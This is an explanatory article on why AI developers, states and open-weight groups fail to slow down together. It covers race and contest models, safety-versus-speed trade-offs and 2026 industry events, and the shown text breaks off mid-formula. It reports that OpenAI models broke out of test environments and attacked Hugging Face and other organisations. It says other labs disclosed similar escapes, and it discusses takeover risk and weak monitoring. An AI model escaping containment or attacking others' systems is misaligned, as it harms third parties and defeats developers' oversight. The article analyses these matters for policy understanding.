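# Coordination failure in AI development: why firms, states and open-source groups struggle to slow down together

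## The developers and the problem they share

A coordination failure is an outcome worse for all parties than one they could have reached by acting together. The standard example is overfishing in a shared sea. Many people who build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) believe their industry is heading for a coordination failure too. They would prefer to slow development and have more time for safety work if everyone slowed at once, but they expect to fall behind the others if they slow alone.

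### Who is building, and what they want

A frontier developer is an organisation that builds AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with Meta trying to catch up. They want revenue to pay for the next, more expensive model, and most of their leaders say they also want the technology to arrive safely. The policy institute Chatham House cites an industry estimate that the largest data-centre operators will make $527 billion in capital investments in 2026, which will need to earn a return. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China. The Chinese companies want to win customers and catch up, while facing American export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs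 of a stronger one.

How far Chinese developers trail American ones depends on the measure. A capability lead is the gap between one developer's best model and a rival's, measured in performance or in months. The research group Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. Stanford's AI Index, however, put the top American and Chinese models only 2.7% apart, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026), and in October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of around 3%. A month later, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months. These figures can all be right, since a small difference in score may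 take many months to make up, but each government can cite whichever one suits its argument.

States fund, buy and regulate AI. They want growth from it, and strategic advantage, meaning the commercial or military power over rivals that comes from a capability lead. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes this line as typical of the view it opposes. Chatham House sees little room for a treaty, because Washington has no reason to bind its companies by international agreement when it can regulate them at home, and Beijing cannot accept inspectors with access to confidential model weights. The European Union has drifted from safety towards competitiveness, and many poorer countries mainly want access. The institute also describes Washington as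 preferring to shield the industry from any regulation, but that description fits the summer of 2026 poorly. By then, the Trump administration had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI to delay the full rollout of another (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The third kind of actor publishes open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can download, run and change. These developers want wide adoption and the freedom to build on one another's work. Willison (2026) quotes a July 2026 letter defending them, which appeals to a "long tradition of learning from, building upon, and improving existing technologies"; Anthropic did not sign it. Some of the companies above also belong to this group. Its best-known member is Moonshot, a Beijing start-up. *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi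 K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 led analysts to say the gap with the United States could narrow within weeks. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones in the first months of 2026. On 3 December, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177.

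### The statement of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). An early version had 1,171 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a paper from September, gives a later count of 1,386.

The signatories start from the companies' belief that they may be close to automating AI research. That would allow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable ones. Progress might then be too fast for anyone to understand or control the results, so society may need more time. But each company and each country, they write, "is under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", and the tools for slowing everyone together do not exist. They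 ask the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of capability progress so that safety work can keep up. Pacing is milder than a halt. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause, only the option of one with a third party to support it.

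The statement shows that people close to the work feel the pressure, including people whose pay depends on going fast, but it shows much less about what their employers would give up. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the text, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped to shape its language. The statement did not bind its signatories to anything, and neither did the calls to slow down that company heads made in September.

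Competition is half of the problem, and the other half is an externality, a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than whoever takes it. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, give the example of a 2018 recall of Volkswagen cars with a possible brake fault in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). A buyer can refuse a car with bad brakes, but a pedestrian it might hit has no such choice. Likewise, an AI company loses money through lost sales and lawsuits when it harms its customers, but loses little when it harms anyone else, so it will spend too little on preventing that harm.

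Askell and colleagues worry about a case that is both an externality and a coordination failure. The two can occur separately. A factory owner may be content to pollute, which is an externality without a coordination failure, and a price war is a coordination failure among sellers that benefits their customers. If every AI company trims its safety work to gain speed, they all finish in roughly the same order as they would have otherwise, but with systems riskier than the public would accept and riskier than the companies themselves would have chosen. The argument requires some advantage in being first, and Askell and colleagues grant that latecomers do better in many markets.

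### Three games that look alike

Game theorists describe such situations with small tables. Suppose a developer and its rival each decide whether to slow down or race, without knowing what the other will do. A race here is a contest in which each developer's reward depends on being ahead, so each gains by moving faster than the others. In each cell, the first number is the developer's payoff and the second is its rival's.

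| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer slows | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| Developer races | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

If the rival slows, the developer gets 7 by racing and 6 by slowing. If the rival races, the developer gets 5 by racing and 3 by slowing. Racing is better whatever the rival does, so both race and get 5 each, although both would get 6 if they slowed. There is also an externality, because a developer that abandons mutual restraint gains 1 while its rival loses 3.

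Developers need enforcement to slow down together, because even a developer certain that its rival would slow down would still race. A penalty for racing of more than 1 removes the gain from racing against a rival that slows, and a penalty of more than 2 makes slowing the better choice even against a rival that races. Someone must be able to impose the penalty, and *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) lists the obstacles to this between states: there is no global authority, software is easy to copy, a state could hide its training runs, and it is uncertain which capabilities are dangerous until someone has built them.

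| Stag hunt | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer slows | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| Developer races | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

The stag hunt is named after Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a stag only together, while any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. In this game, a developer that expects its rival to slow down does best by slowing down too. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable once reached. A nervous developer will race, because racing never yields less than 3, while slowing down when the rival races yields 1.

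The players lack assurance that their rivals will slow down. With these payoffs, a developer should slow if it thinks the chance that its rival will slow is better than two in three. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which calls this game a trust dilemma and applies it to the United States and China, makes restraint look much easier. It assigns 10 to mutual restraint, 1 to mutual racing, 2 to racing alone and 0 to being left behind, which lowers the threshold to one in nine. The paper therefore concludes that verification, meaning outside checks that a party is keeping an agreement, could work even if it were far from perfect. The logic is sound, but the low threshold depends on the large gap between 10 and 1, which the paper argues for but does not measure.

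| Chicken | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer slows | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| Developer races | 7, 3 | 2, 2 |

This game differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in the cell for mutual racing, which is now the worst result, as when two drivers head straight at each other and neither swerves. A developer that is sure its rival will race should give way and accept a payoff of 3. Each therefore wants the other to yield and has reason to appear committed to racing, for instance by spending so much on data centres that it cannot afford to leave them idle.

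The solution to chicken is for both players to commit to slowing down before either commits to racing. Katzke and Futerman distinguish commitment from verification, which makes cheating visible but leaves the payoffs unchanged. A commitment changes the payoffs, as when a government stakes its credibility on a public promise. They doubt that any realistic promise between states is strong enough when survival is at stake. If they are right, chicken is harder to solve than the stag hunt they think states are playing.

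### Which game is it?

Developers who mistake a prisoner's dilemma for a stag hunt will exchange assurances and then break them. The opposite mistake leads them to dismiss as naive an agreement that would have held, and to race instead, which gives their rivals a reason to race too.

The structure turns on a few quantities that nobody has measured. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study from the research organisation RAND, reduce the matter to one comparison. Two countries are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can stand in for human thought in most work. The country that gets there first receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first; if only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. Acceleration by either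 brings a shared cost c on both, which stands for catastrophe or the risk of it. Accelerating while the other holds back is then worth

(0.5 − x)(A − B)

before that cost. If the gain exceeds c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller than c, they are in a stag hunt.

The tables above use this method, with A at 10, B at 2 and x at one quarter, so that the gain from breaking away is 2. Setting c at 1 produces the prisoner's dilemma, and raising it to 3 produces the stag hunt. Chicken cannot arise in the RAND model, because c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. This assumes that a second country adds no danger by joining the race, which is questionable because two hurried projects may well be more dangerous than one. Keeping c at 1 but adding a further loss of 3 when both race produces the table for chicken.

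*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, derives the same switch from the probability p that a newly built superintelligence escapes control. If winning has value W, a catastrophe has value −D, and doing nothing has value zero, then building alone has an expected value of (1 − p)W − pD. This is positive only when p is below W/(W + D), and above that threshold the game is a stag hunt. The threshold is one way to express risk tolerance, the chance of disaster an actor will accept for a given gain. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good will accept a risk of up to 10%, while someone who thinks it is 99 times as bad will accept up to 1%.

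By that calculation, several company heads should already see a stag hunt. The essay notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% or more, while Altman has said only that it is "not zero". But a stated probability is little help without the ratio, which nobody publishes. Some may also value victory more highly than the essay allows. One reader replied that fast progress might determine whether an ageing decision-maker dies or lives more or less indefinitely.

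Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the value of winning the race. They start with the payoffs as they think the racers see them, which are 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. They then argue that racing is more dangerous than its advocates admit, which lowers the 2 to 1, and that theft of model weights or sabotage could prevent the winner from gaining lasting dominance, which lowers the 4 to 3. With these changes, racing is no better than restraint if the other side holds back. In 2025 they also doubted that China was racing to AGI, whereas Chatham House treats AGI as the key goal of an intense contest between the United States and China.

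*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also written for RAND, is more pessimistic. Root's model starts as a prisoner's dilemma in which the two powers sabotage each other. New weapons and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike make the dilemma worse, and cooperation becomes possible only after he adds dangers that build up for both sides.

The two sides may also be playing different games. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a leader and a laggard, and find conditions under which the leader does best to pause for fear of catastrophe, while the laggard does best to race for a chance to overtake. Reassurance from the leader would not change the laggard's mind. Even between equals, a stag hunt fails if one player sees it as a prisoner's dilemma, because that player will race and the other, knowing this,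 will race too. Coordination therefore depends on each side's view of the danger and on what each believes about the other's view. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it helps to establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary.

All these models have two players, but AI development involves many more. If a single defector can spoil an agreement, each developer needs assurance that all the others will comply. A developer that is 95% confident that each of twenty rivals will comply, and treats their decisions as independent, can be only about 36% confident that all of them will. That is well below the two-in-three confidence required in the stag hunt above.

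## How competition cuts into safety

In the games above, each developer can only slow down or race. In practice, developers choose how much care to take, such as how long to test a model, how many people to assign to monitoring it, and whether to hold back a release when a result looks odd. All of this takes time that a rival can use to get ahead. Economists and philosophers have therefore built models in which competitors choose how much safety to give up. These models show how far competitors might go and what makes the problem worse.

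### A race in which care costs ground

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a model that much later work builds on. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, its skill at building AI, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's own level of safety, and otherwise works as intended.

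A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it values a rival's safe success no more than a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and suppose the stronger one picks safety s. The weaker team can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − lead, where the lead is the difference in capability. Winning that way is worth just under s − lead, because that is its chance of avoiding disaster. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The weaker team therefore stays behind as long as

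s − lead ≤ (1 − e)s

which simplifies to s ≤ lead/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses lead/e, or 1 if lead/e is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%. The weaker team then gets the same payoff, 0.1, whether it wins by cutting its own safety to just under 0.1 or concedes and gets half of 0.2. If the leader had chosen a safety of 0.5, its rival could have won with just under 0.4, which beats the 0.25 it would get by conceding. At this level of enmity, complete safety requires a lead of at least 0.5.

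The leader in this example does not want to take risks and would choose complete safety if it were alone. It gives up 80% of that safety because of a threat its rival never carries out. The 80% figure is not a forecast. Dropping every precaution raises a team's score by 1, so if full precautions would take a developer ten months, a lead of 0.1 equals one month. Whether a lead is long or short therefore depends on how much time safety work takes.

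### More rivals, and more knowledge of them

To study larger races, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, skill decides the race and cutting corners gains little. When µ is close to zero, every team drops all precautions. Their formulas give these chances of disaster, depending on what the teams know:

| Setting | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know all capabilities |
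|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Two teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams increase the danger in every case in the table. When no team knows any team's capability, even its own, trimming safety by a small amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by µ, however many rivals it has. But the cut adds to the risk of disaster only if that team wins, which happens one time in n when there are n equal teams. Balancing the gain against the risk gives a safety level of µ/(en), so each team takes more risk as the number of teams grows. When all capabilities are public, extra teams add danger by making it more likely that the top two are close in capability.

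However, more teams make the race safer if teams know only their own capability and µ is high. With µ at 6 and e at 0.5, the risk is about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that knowing more can make the race more dangerous. In their model, the race is safest when teams don't know how capable any team is, including their own. When enmity between teams is high, it can be most dangerous when they know everything, because close rivals then discover that they are close. They call this an information hazard, a harm that comes from spreading true information. If this held generally, it would complicate agreements to slow down together, because checking compliance means letting others see how far each developer has got.

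In the preliminary draft *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) trace the result to an extreme assumption in the original model, that the team with the better score always wins, however small its lead. They add luck to the model and use a number m, which they call decisiveness, to measure how reliably the better score wins. At m = 6, a team that is 0.1 ahead wins about 65% of the time. The original model is the limit as m goes to infinity.

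In their worked example, with µ at 1.44 and e at 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above 6. Below that, public knowledge is safer because teams that find they are far apart stop cutting corners, while a team that knows only its own strength can never rule out a close finish. Total ignorance is at least as safe as either, but no developer can choose it. Armstrong and colleagues thought it a fair description of AI research in 2013, when nobody knew how hard the problem was, but it doesn't fit companies that publish test scores with every release.

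Nobody has measured m for the AI industry. Emery and colleagues suggest that it is high if progress comes from adding computing power to known methods, and low if it depends on ideas researchers have yet to find. Their paper removes the general case for secrecy, but because m is unmeasured, it does not prove that openness is safe.

The race generally gets worse when the model allows any team's system to cause a disaster, not just the winner's. This is partly because losers tend to be weak teams that took more risks, and partly because each team relies on the others' precautions and takes fewer of its own.

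### One budget for speed and safety

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, look at money and computing power instead of skill. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of "doom" but delays arrival. If more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more on speed and less on safety. Dziuda says in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that "the more firms you have, the riskier the race becomes".

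The argument that competition shifts resources from safety to speed assumes that the total is fixed. In practice, new firms often bring in new investors, so an industry can spend more on safety overall even if each firm spends a smaller share of its budget on it. The larger total helps when the work produces techniques that every developer can copy, but each developer has to fund careful testing of its models from its own budget.

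The model also has a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them; below that size, they expect to gain from it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose ten equal firms are racing, the winner of a safe race gains 10, and every firm loses 100 in a disaster. If the chance of disaster is 20% whoever wins, AGI is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 to the firm that builds it. But a firm that drops out still faces an expected loss of 20, because the other nine carry on. Staying in gives it a one-in-ten chance of winning, which adds 0.8 to its expected value, so all ten firms keep racing.

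This reasoning assumes that the disaster would hit bystanders as hard as participants, which is plausible for the worst cases, and that a firm's departure would barely change the danger. In the example, the firm would do better to leave if doing so cut the chance of disaster from 20% to below 19.2%. A small firm that is behind can honestly say that the race would go on unchanged without it, but that is harder for the leader of the field to claim.

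Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues use the result to explain why company heads can warn of catastrophe, ask for regulation and invest billions at the same time. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how the fear of being pre-empted can lead developers to race even at an expected loss. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but that the effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical size. With few firms, extra resources can lower the risk, since developers can put more into both speed and safety. A government that rations computing power in a market of two or three firms might therefore raise the risk.

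The effect of adding competitors is less settled than this suggests. A year earlier, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion. In that model, players choose how far to push an unsafe activity that threatens all of them once it passes an unknown threshold. The danger arises once there are two competitors, and additional ones make the players less reckless. A sixth company therefore makes matters worse in one of Polborn's models and better in the other. Both models give reason to worry about going from one developer to two, but AI development passed that point long ago.

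In all of these models, firms spend less on safety to go faster. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, shows that safety can suffer even if no company cuts its safety budget. In his model, the labs always give safety research 5% of their computing power and choose only how much to put into making their AI more capable. A lab that moves faster has less time to learn about safety before it reaches dangerous levels of capability, and a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level to about 36% of what it would have been.

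Gan models three labs progressing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the labs race, they take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, set to maximise the labs' own joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%. Forcing every racing lab to raise the share of its resources devoted to safety from 5% to 25% lowers the chance only to 53.6%. If Gan is right, requiring labs to spend more on safety would reduce the risk much less than limiting their speed.

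The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then adjusted how strongly the labs in his model respond to the contest until they chose to race at that speed. His claim that the contest for leadership matters more than the externality depends on these choices. On his preferred average, the contest accounts for 65% of the difference in risk between racing and coordination, but only 44% if one starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe. The mechanism holds under any such adjustment as long as safety knowledge takes time to build up and an extra month of learning reduces risk more than an extra month of exposure to dangerous systems adds to it.

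### Releasing before the tests are done

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, models how two competing firms decide when to release technologies that may be unsafe. Each firm can release its technology now, or test it for a period and release it later if the tests find no fault. A firm with the market to itself earns 1 per period from a safe technology, while an unsafe one costs the firm L in liability. A firm that releases first keeps more than half the market when its rival enters.

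Suppose each technology has a 20% chance of being unsafe, L is 5, and testing would catch every fault. Releasing now loses 0.2 on average in the first period (0.8 − 0.2 × 5), so two firms that acted as one would wait. But suppose a firm that releases alone will later have 80% of the market instead of 50% if both technologies turn out to be safe, and that later profits count as much as early ones. If the two risks are independent, both technologies are safe 64% of the time, and the advantage is worth 0.64 × 0.3 = 0.192, slightly less than the loss. If the technologies are built alike, with a correlation of 0.5 between their risks, both are safe 72% of the time and the advantage is worth 0.216. Both firms then release untested products, although each would have earned more if both had waited.

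Similarity matters because a head start is valuable only against a rival with a sound product. The worry is realistic for AI, where most developers use much the same methods.

Even with independent risks, both firms may still rush. If one has already released, the other would share the first-period market with it, so its expected loss from releasing untested halves to 0.1, which is less than the advantage of 0.192. As in the stag hunt, both waiting and rushing are stable if the firms do the same thing. Choi and colleagues call this rush a race driven by FOMO, the fear of missing out, and in their model it greatly widens the range of cases in which firms release too soon.

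Competition can also make firms too slow. When testing is unreliable and the technologies are alike, each firm wants the other to release first so that it can learn what goes wrong. As the chance that the technology is unsafe rises, the firms go from rushing, to waiting for each other, to not releasing in the first period. Waiting for a rival depends on the assumption that withdrawing a faulty product ends the harm, which makes the rival's release a useful experiment. That assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but much less so for a system that has copied itself somewhere its developer cannot reach.

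A monopoly would not necessarily take enough care either. Choi and colleagues find that a single firm picks the right release date only if its liability is adjusted for the benefits it creates for others. If consumers gain twice as much as the firm earns, for example, the firm should pay for a third of the harm. If it pays less, it will be willing to release at risks that society would not accept. Merging all the developers would therefore end the competition between them but would not remove the externality.

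### What the companies have done

In September 2026, The New York Times reported the best-documented case of a company putting a deadline ahead of a security warning. Business Standard also ran the article, as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives that they feared the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures. Months after the warning, OpenAI models broke out of their test environments and attacked the start-up Hugging Face and other organisations.

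According to a Chinese summary of the article, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), an OpenAI spokesman replied that the company took every safety report seriously, needed to improve faster, and had slowed some of its development work.

The emails are good evidence that a release date took priority over a safety concern. They are weaker evidence that competition was the reason, because a company without rivals also has release dates. Joshua Saxe of the firm Abundant Security, judging from outside OpenAI, told the newspaper that its security was what one would expect of a laboratory more intent on beating competitors than on protecting its own infrastructure. Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed similar escapes, which suggests a shared cause. That cause could be competition or the difficulty of containing models that are good at hacking.

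David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, resigned and published an essay criticizing the company's culture. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI's trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures are growing as the systems become more capable. In the Toulouse model, learning from releases makes sense while mistakes are small and reversible, and Robinson thinks they are ceasing to be small. NV's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*, which relays a report by Axios, says that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic accused their managers in November of putting winning the race above safety.

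Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed, write in their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that they "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly" until their dismissal, which they say has made former colleagues afraid to do so. They have an obvious interest in the matter, but their grievance gave them little reason to praise the company's earlier openness unless they meant it. Perhaps OpenAI's executives were free to ignore the concerns that staff raised openly.

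However, OpenAI does not always trade away safety to gain time. It had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026), the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (凤凰网, 2026) adds that OpenAI had also paused the training of its most advanced model.

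It is harder to say how much OpenAI gave up by this decision. It had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks before, so it still had a new product to sell, and by November it had a successor on the market, GPT-6.2 Astra (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, November 2026). The shelving also came after the attack on Hugging Face had started a worldwide argument about AI safety. By then another failure would have hurt OpenAI itself, so it had a selfish reason as well as an ethical one to hold back. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had given a less commercial reason for caution earlier that month. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him as writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Any company would find it easier to keep to its standards through a delay of weeks than through a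 long delay while a rival sold something better.

### Whether reliability sells

All this assumes that careful developers fall behind their competitors. Some people reply that care also wins customers. In *AI arms race*, a discussion of the Armstrong model on LessWrong, one reader argued that teams have reason to be safe, at least in some respects, because their systems must work in the real world. A business will not hand its accounts to an agent that invents figures or ignores instructions. Hopes for a "race to the top", in which developers try to outdo one another on safety, rest partly on this argument.

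The model can easily include customers' preference for reliable systems. Suppose this preference offsets half of the competitive disadvantage that precautions create. A rival must then cut its safety twice as far to close the same gap. In the earlier example, with a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety rises from 0.2 to 0.4. If the preference offset the whole disadvantage, the leader could be completely safe without any competitive loss.

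Customers reward safety mainly when they can see it and benefit from it. A firm that gets good code from a model has little reason to ask whether an earlier version attacked somebody else's servers during a test, because the firm itself would not have been harmed. In the worst case, the market cannot reward care at all, because a catastrophe would ruin the careful companies along with the careless one.

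Buyers' demand for reliability can also speed up the race, a difficulty Choi and colleagues touch on when they explain the first firm's larger market share. That share can be read as a premium for safety, because the firm that released early and had no accident has a proven product, while the latecomer's is still in doubt. If buyers trust only a record of safe use, a developer earns their trust by releasing early and being lucky enough to avoid an accident. Their demand would reward patience only if they believed a developer's tests enough to accept before release that its product was safe.

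## When a small lead is worth a great deal

A developer that waits for its tests to finish may fall a few weeks or months behind its rivals. In most industries a delay like this does little harm, and a carmaker that launches two months late still sells cars. Some people think AI is different, because a contest can turn a small difference in strength into a large difference in the chance of winning, and because a lead in AI may grow by itself.

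### Small differences in a decisive contest

Economists describe the first effect with a contest function. Each competitor puts in an amount x of whatever counts, such as computing power or talent, and its chance of winning is

x^m / (the sum of every competitor's x^m)

The exponent m measures how decisive the contest is, the same role it plays in the model of Emery and colleagues. A raffle has an m of 1, so someone who buys 5% more tickets than their only rival wins 51% of the time. At higher values of m, the same 5% counts for much more:

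| Chance of winning with 5% more input | m = 1 | m = 20 | m = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against one rival | 51% | 73% | 92% |
| Against four equal rivals | 21% | 40% | 74% |

This determines how much a developer will pay for a small improvement. Between two equal rivals, 1% more input raises the chance of winning by a quarter of a percentage point at m = 1 and by about 5 points at m = 20. If winning is worth $100 billion, the extra 1% is worth about $250 million at m = 1 and $5 billion at m = 20. A safety test that uses up 1% of a developer's resources costs it the same amount in expected winnings. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, which fits this calculation.

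Today's contest for customers does not look very decisive, since several AI companies sell competing models. The case for a high m depends on a future prize that only one party can hold, such as the ability to disable a rival's defences.

### Leads that grow by themselves

The second effect is compounding. Suppose AI helps with AI research, so a developer's capability C grows at a speed proportional to C^k. The exponent k represents how strongly better AI speeds up further AI progress. If k is 1, two rivals improve by the same percentage each month, and the ratio of their capabilities stays constant. If k is above 1, the stronger rival improves by a higher percentage and the ratio grows. If k is below 1, the ratio shrinks.

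The size of k matters enormously. Take a leader that starts 10% ahead, and compare the two when the laggard has become ten times as capable as it was at the start:

| k | Leader's capability divided by the laggard's |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 1.10 |
| 1.5 | 1.37 |
| 2 | 11 |

At k = 2, the formula gives the leader infinite capability soon afterwards, so in reality some limit must intervene before then.

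The gap in time, however, stays fixed whatever k is, because both rivals climb the same curve and the laggard reaches each level the same amount of time after the leader. A developer four months behind stays four months behind, but if k is above 1, the amount of progress made in four months keeps growing. The delay grows only if the leader gains something the laggard lacks, for instance by using its best models for its own research without releasing them, and it shrinks if the laggard can copy the leader.

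Recursive self-improvement is the case in which k is high enough for AI to drive its own progress. The evidence for it was thin in spring 2026. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, but that two straight lines fit the data best, the steeper one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. That pattern fits a change of method in 2024 at least as well as it fits a feedback loop.

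Stronger evidence came in November from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks to interview about fifteen employees and study internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

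The estimate is fragile. Other analyses of the same data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers cannot check this finding because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out. A k above 1 would produce an acceleration caused by AI, but one year of such acceleration at one company does not show that k will stay above 1.

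Bottlenecks can hold k down even when AI becomes very good at part of the work. Anthropic had reported an eightfold rise in its code output, and in a note that METR published in July, Thomas Kwa explained why this need not mean eight times as much research. Research also requires other work, such as deciding which experiments to run. If code is of little use without more of that other work, an eightfold rise in code implies that coding became at least 23 times faster, while research as a whole sped up much less. Not all of Kwa's colleagues at METR accept his assumptions.

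Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that mattered most to METR's conclusions, saying it did not want confidential details to help its rivals move faster. It would have had little reason to do this if it thought a lead of a few months was worthless. The secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to judge when a slowdown is needed. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

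### Racing at an expected loss

Someone who believes that a small lead will decide everything may race even when they expect to be worse off for it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper by the finance researcher David Tan that first appeared in December 2025, analyzes this problem for two states close to building AGI. Investment theory usually advises waiting before taking an expensive, irreversible step with an uncertain result, because waiting lets the investor learn more and avoid a costly mistake.

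In Tan's model, the first state to deploy AGI pays a cost I. With probability π the AGI works as intended, and in the simplest version the first state then gets its whole value V and the other gets nothing. If the AGI fails, both suffer a disaster that costs each of them D. More time for safety research raises π. The expected payoffs are

First to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I

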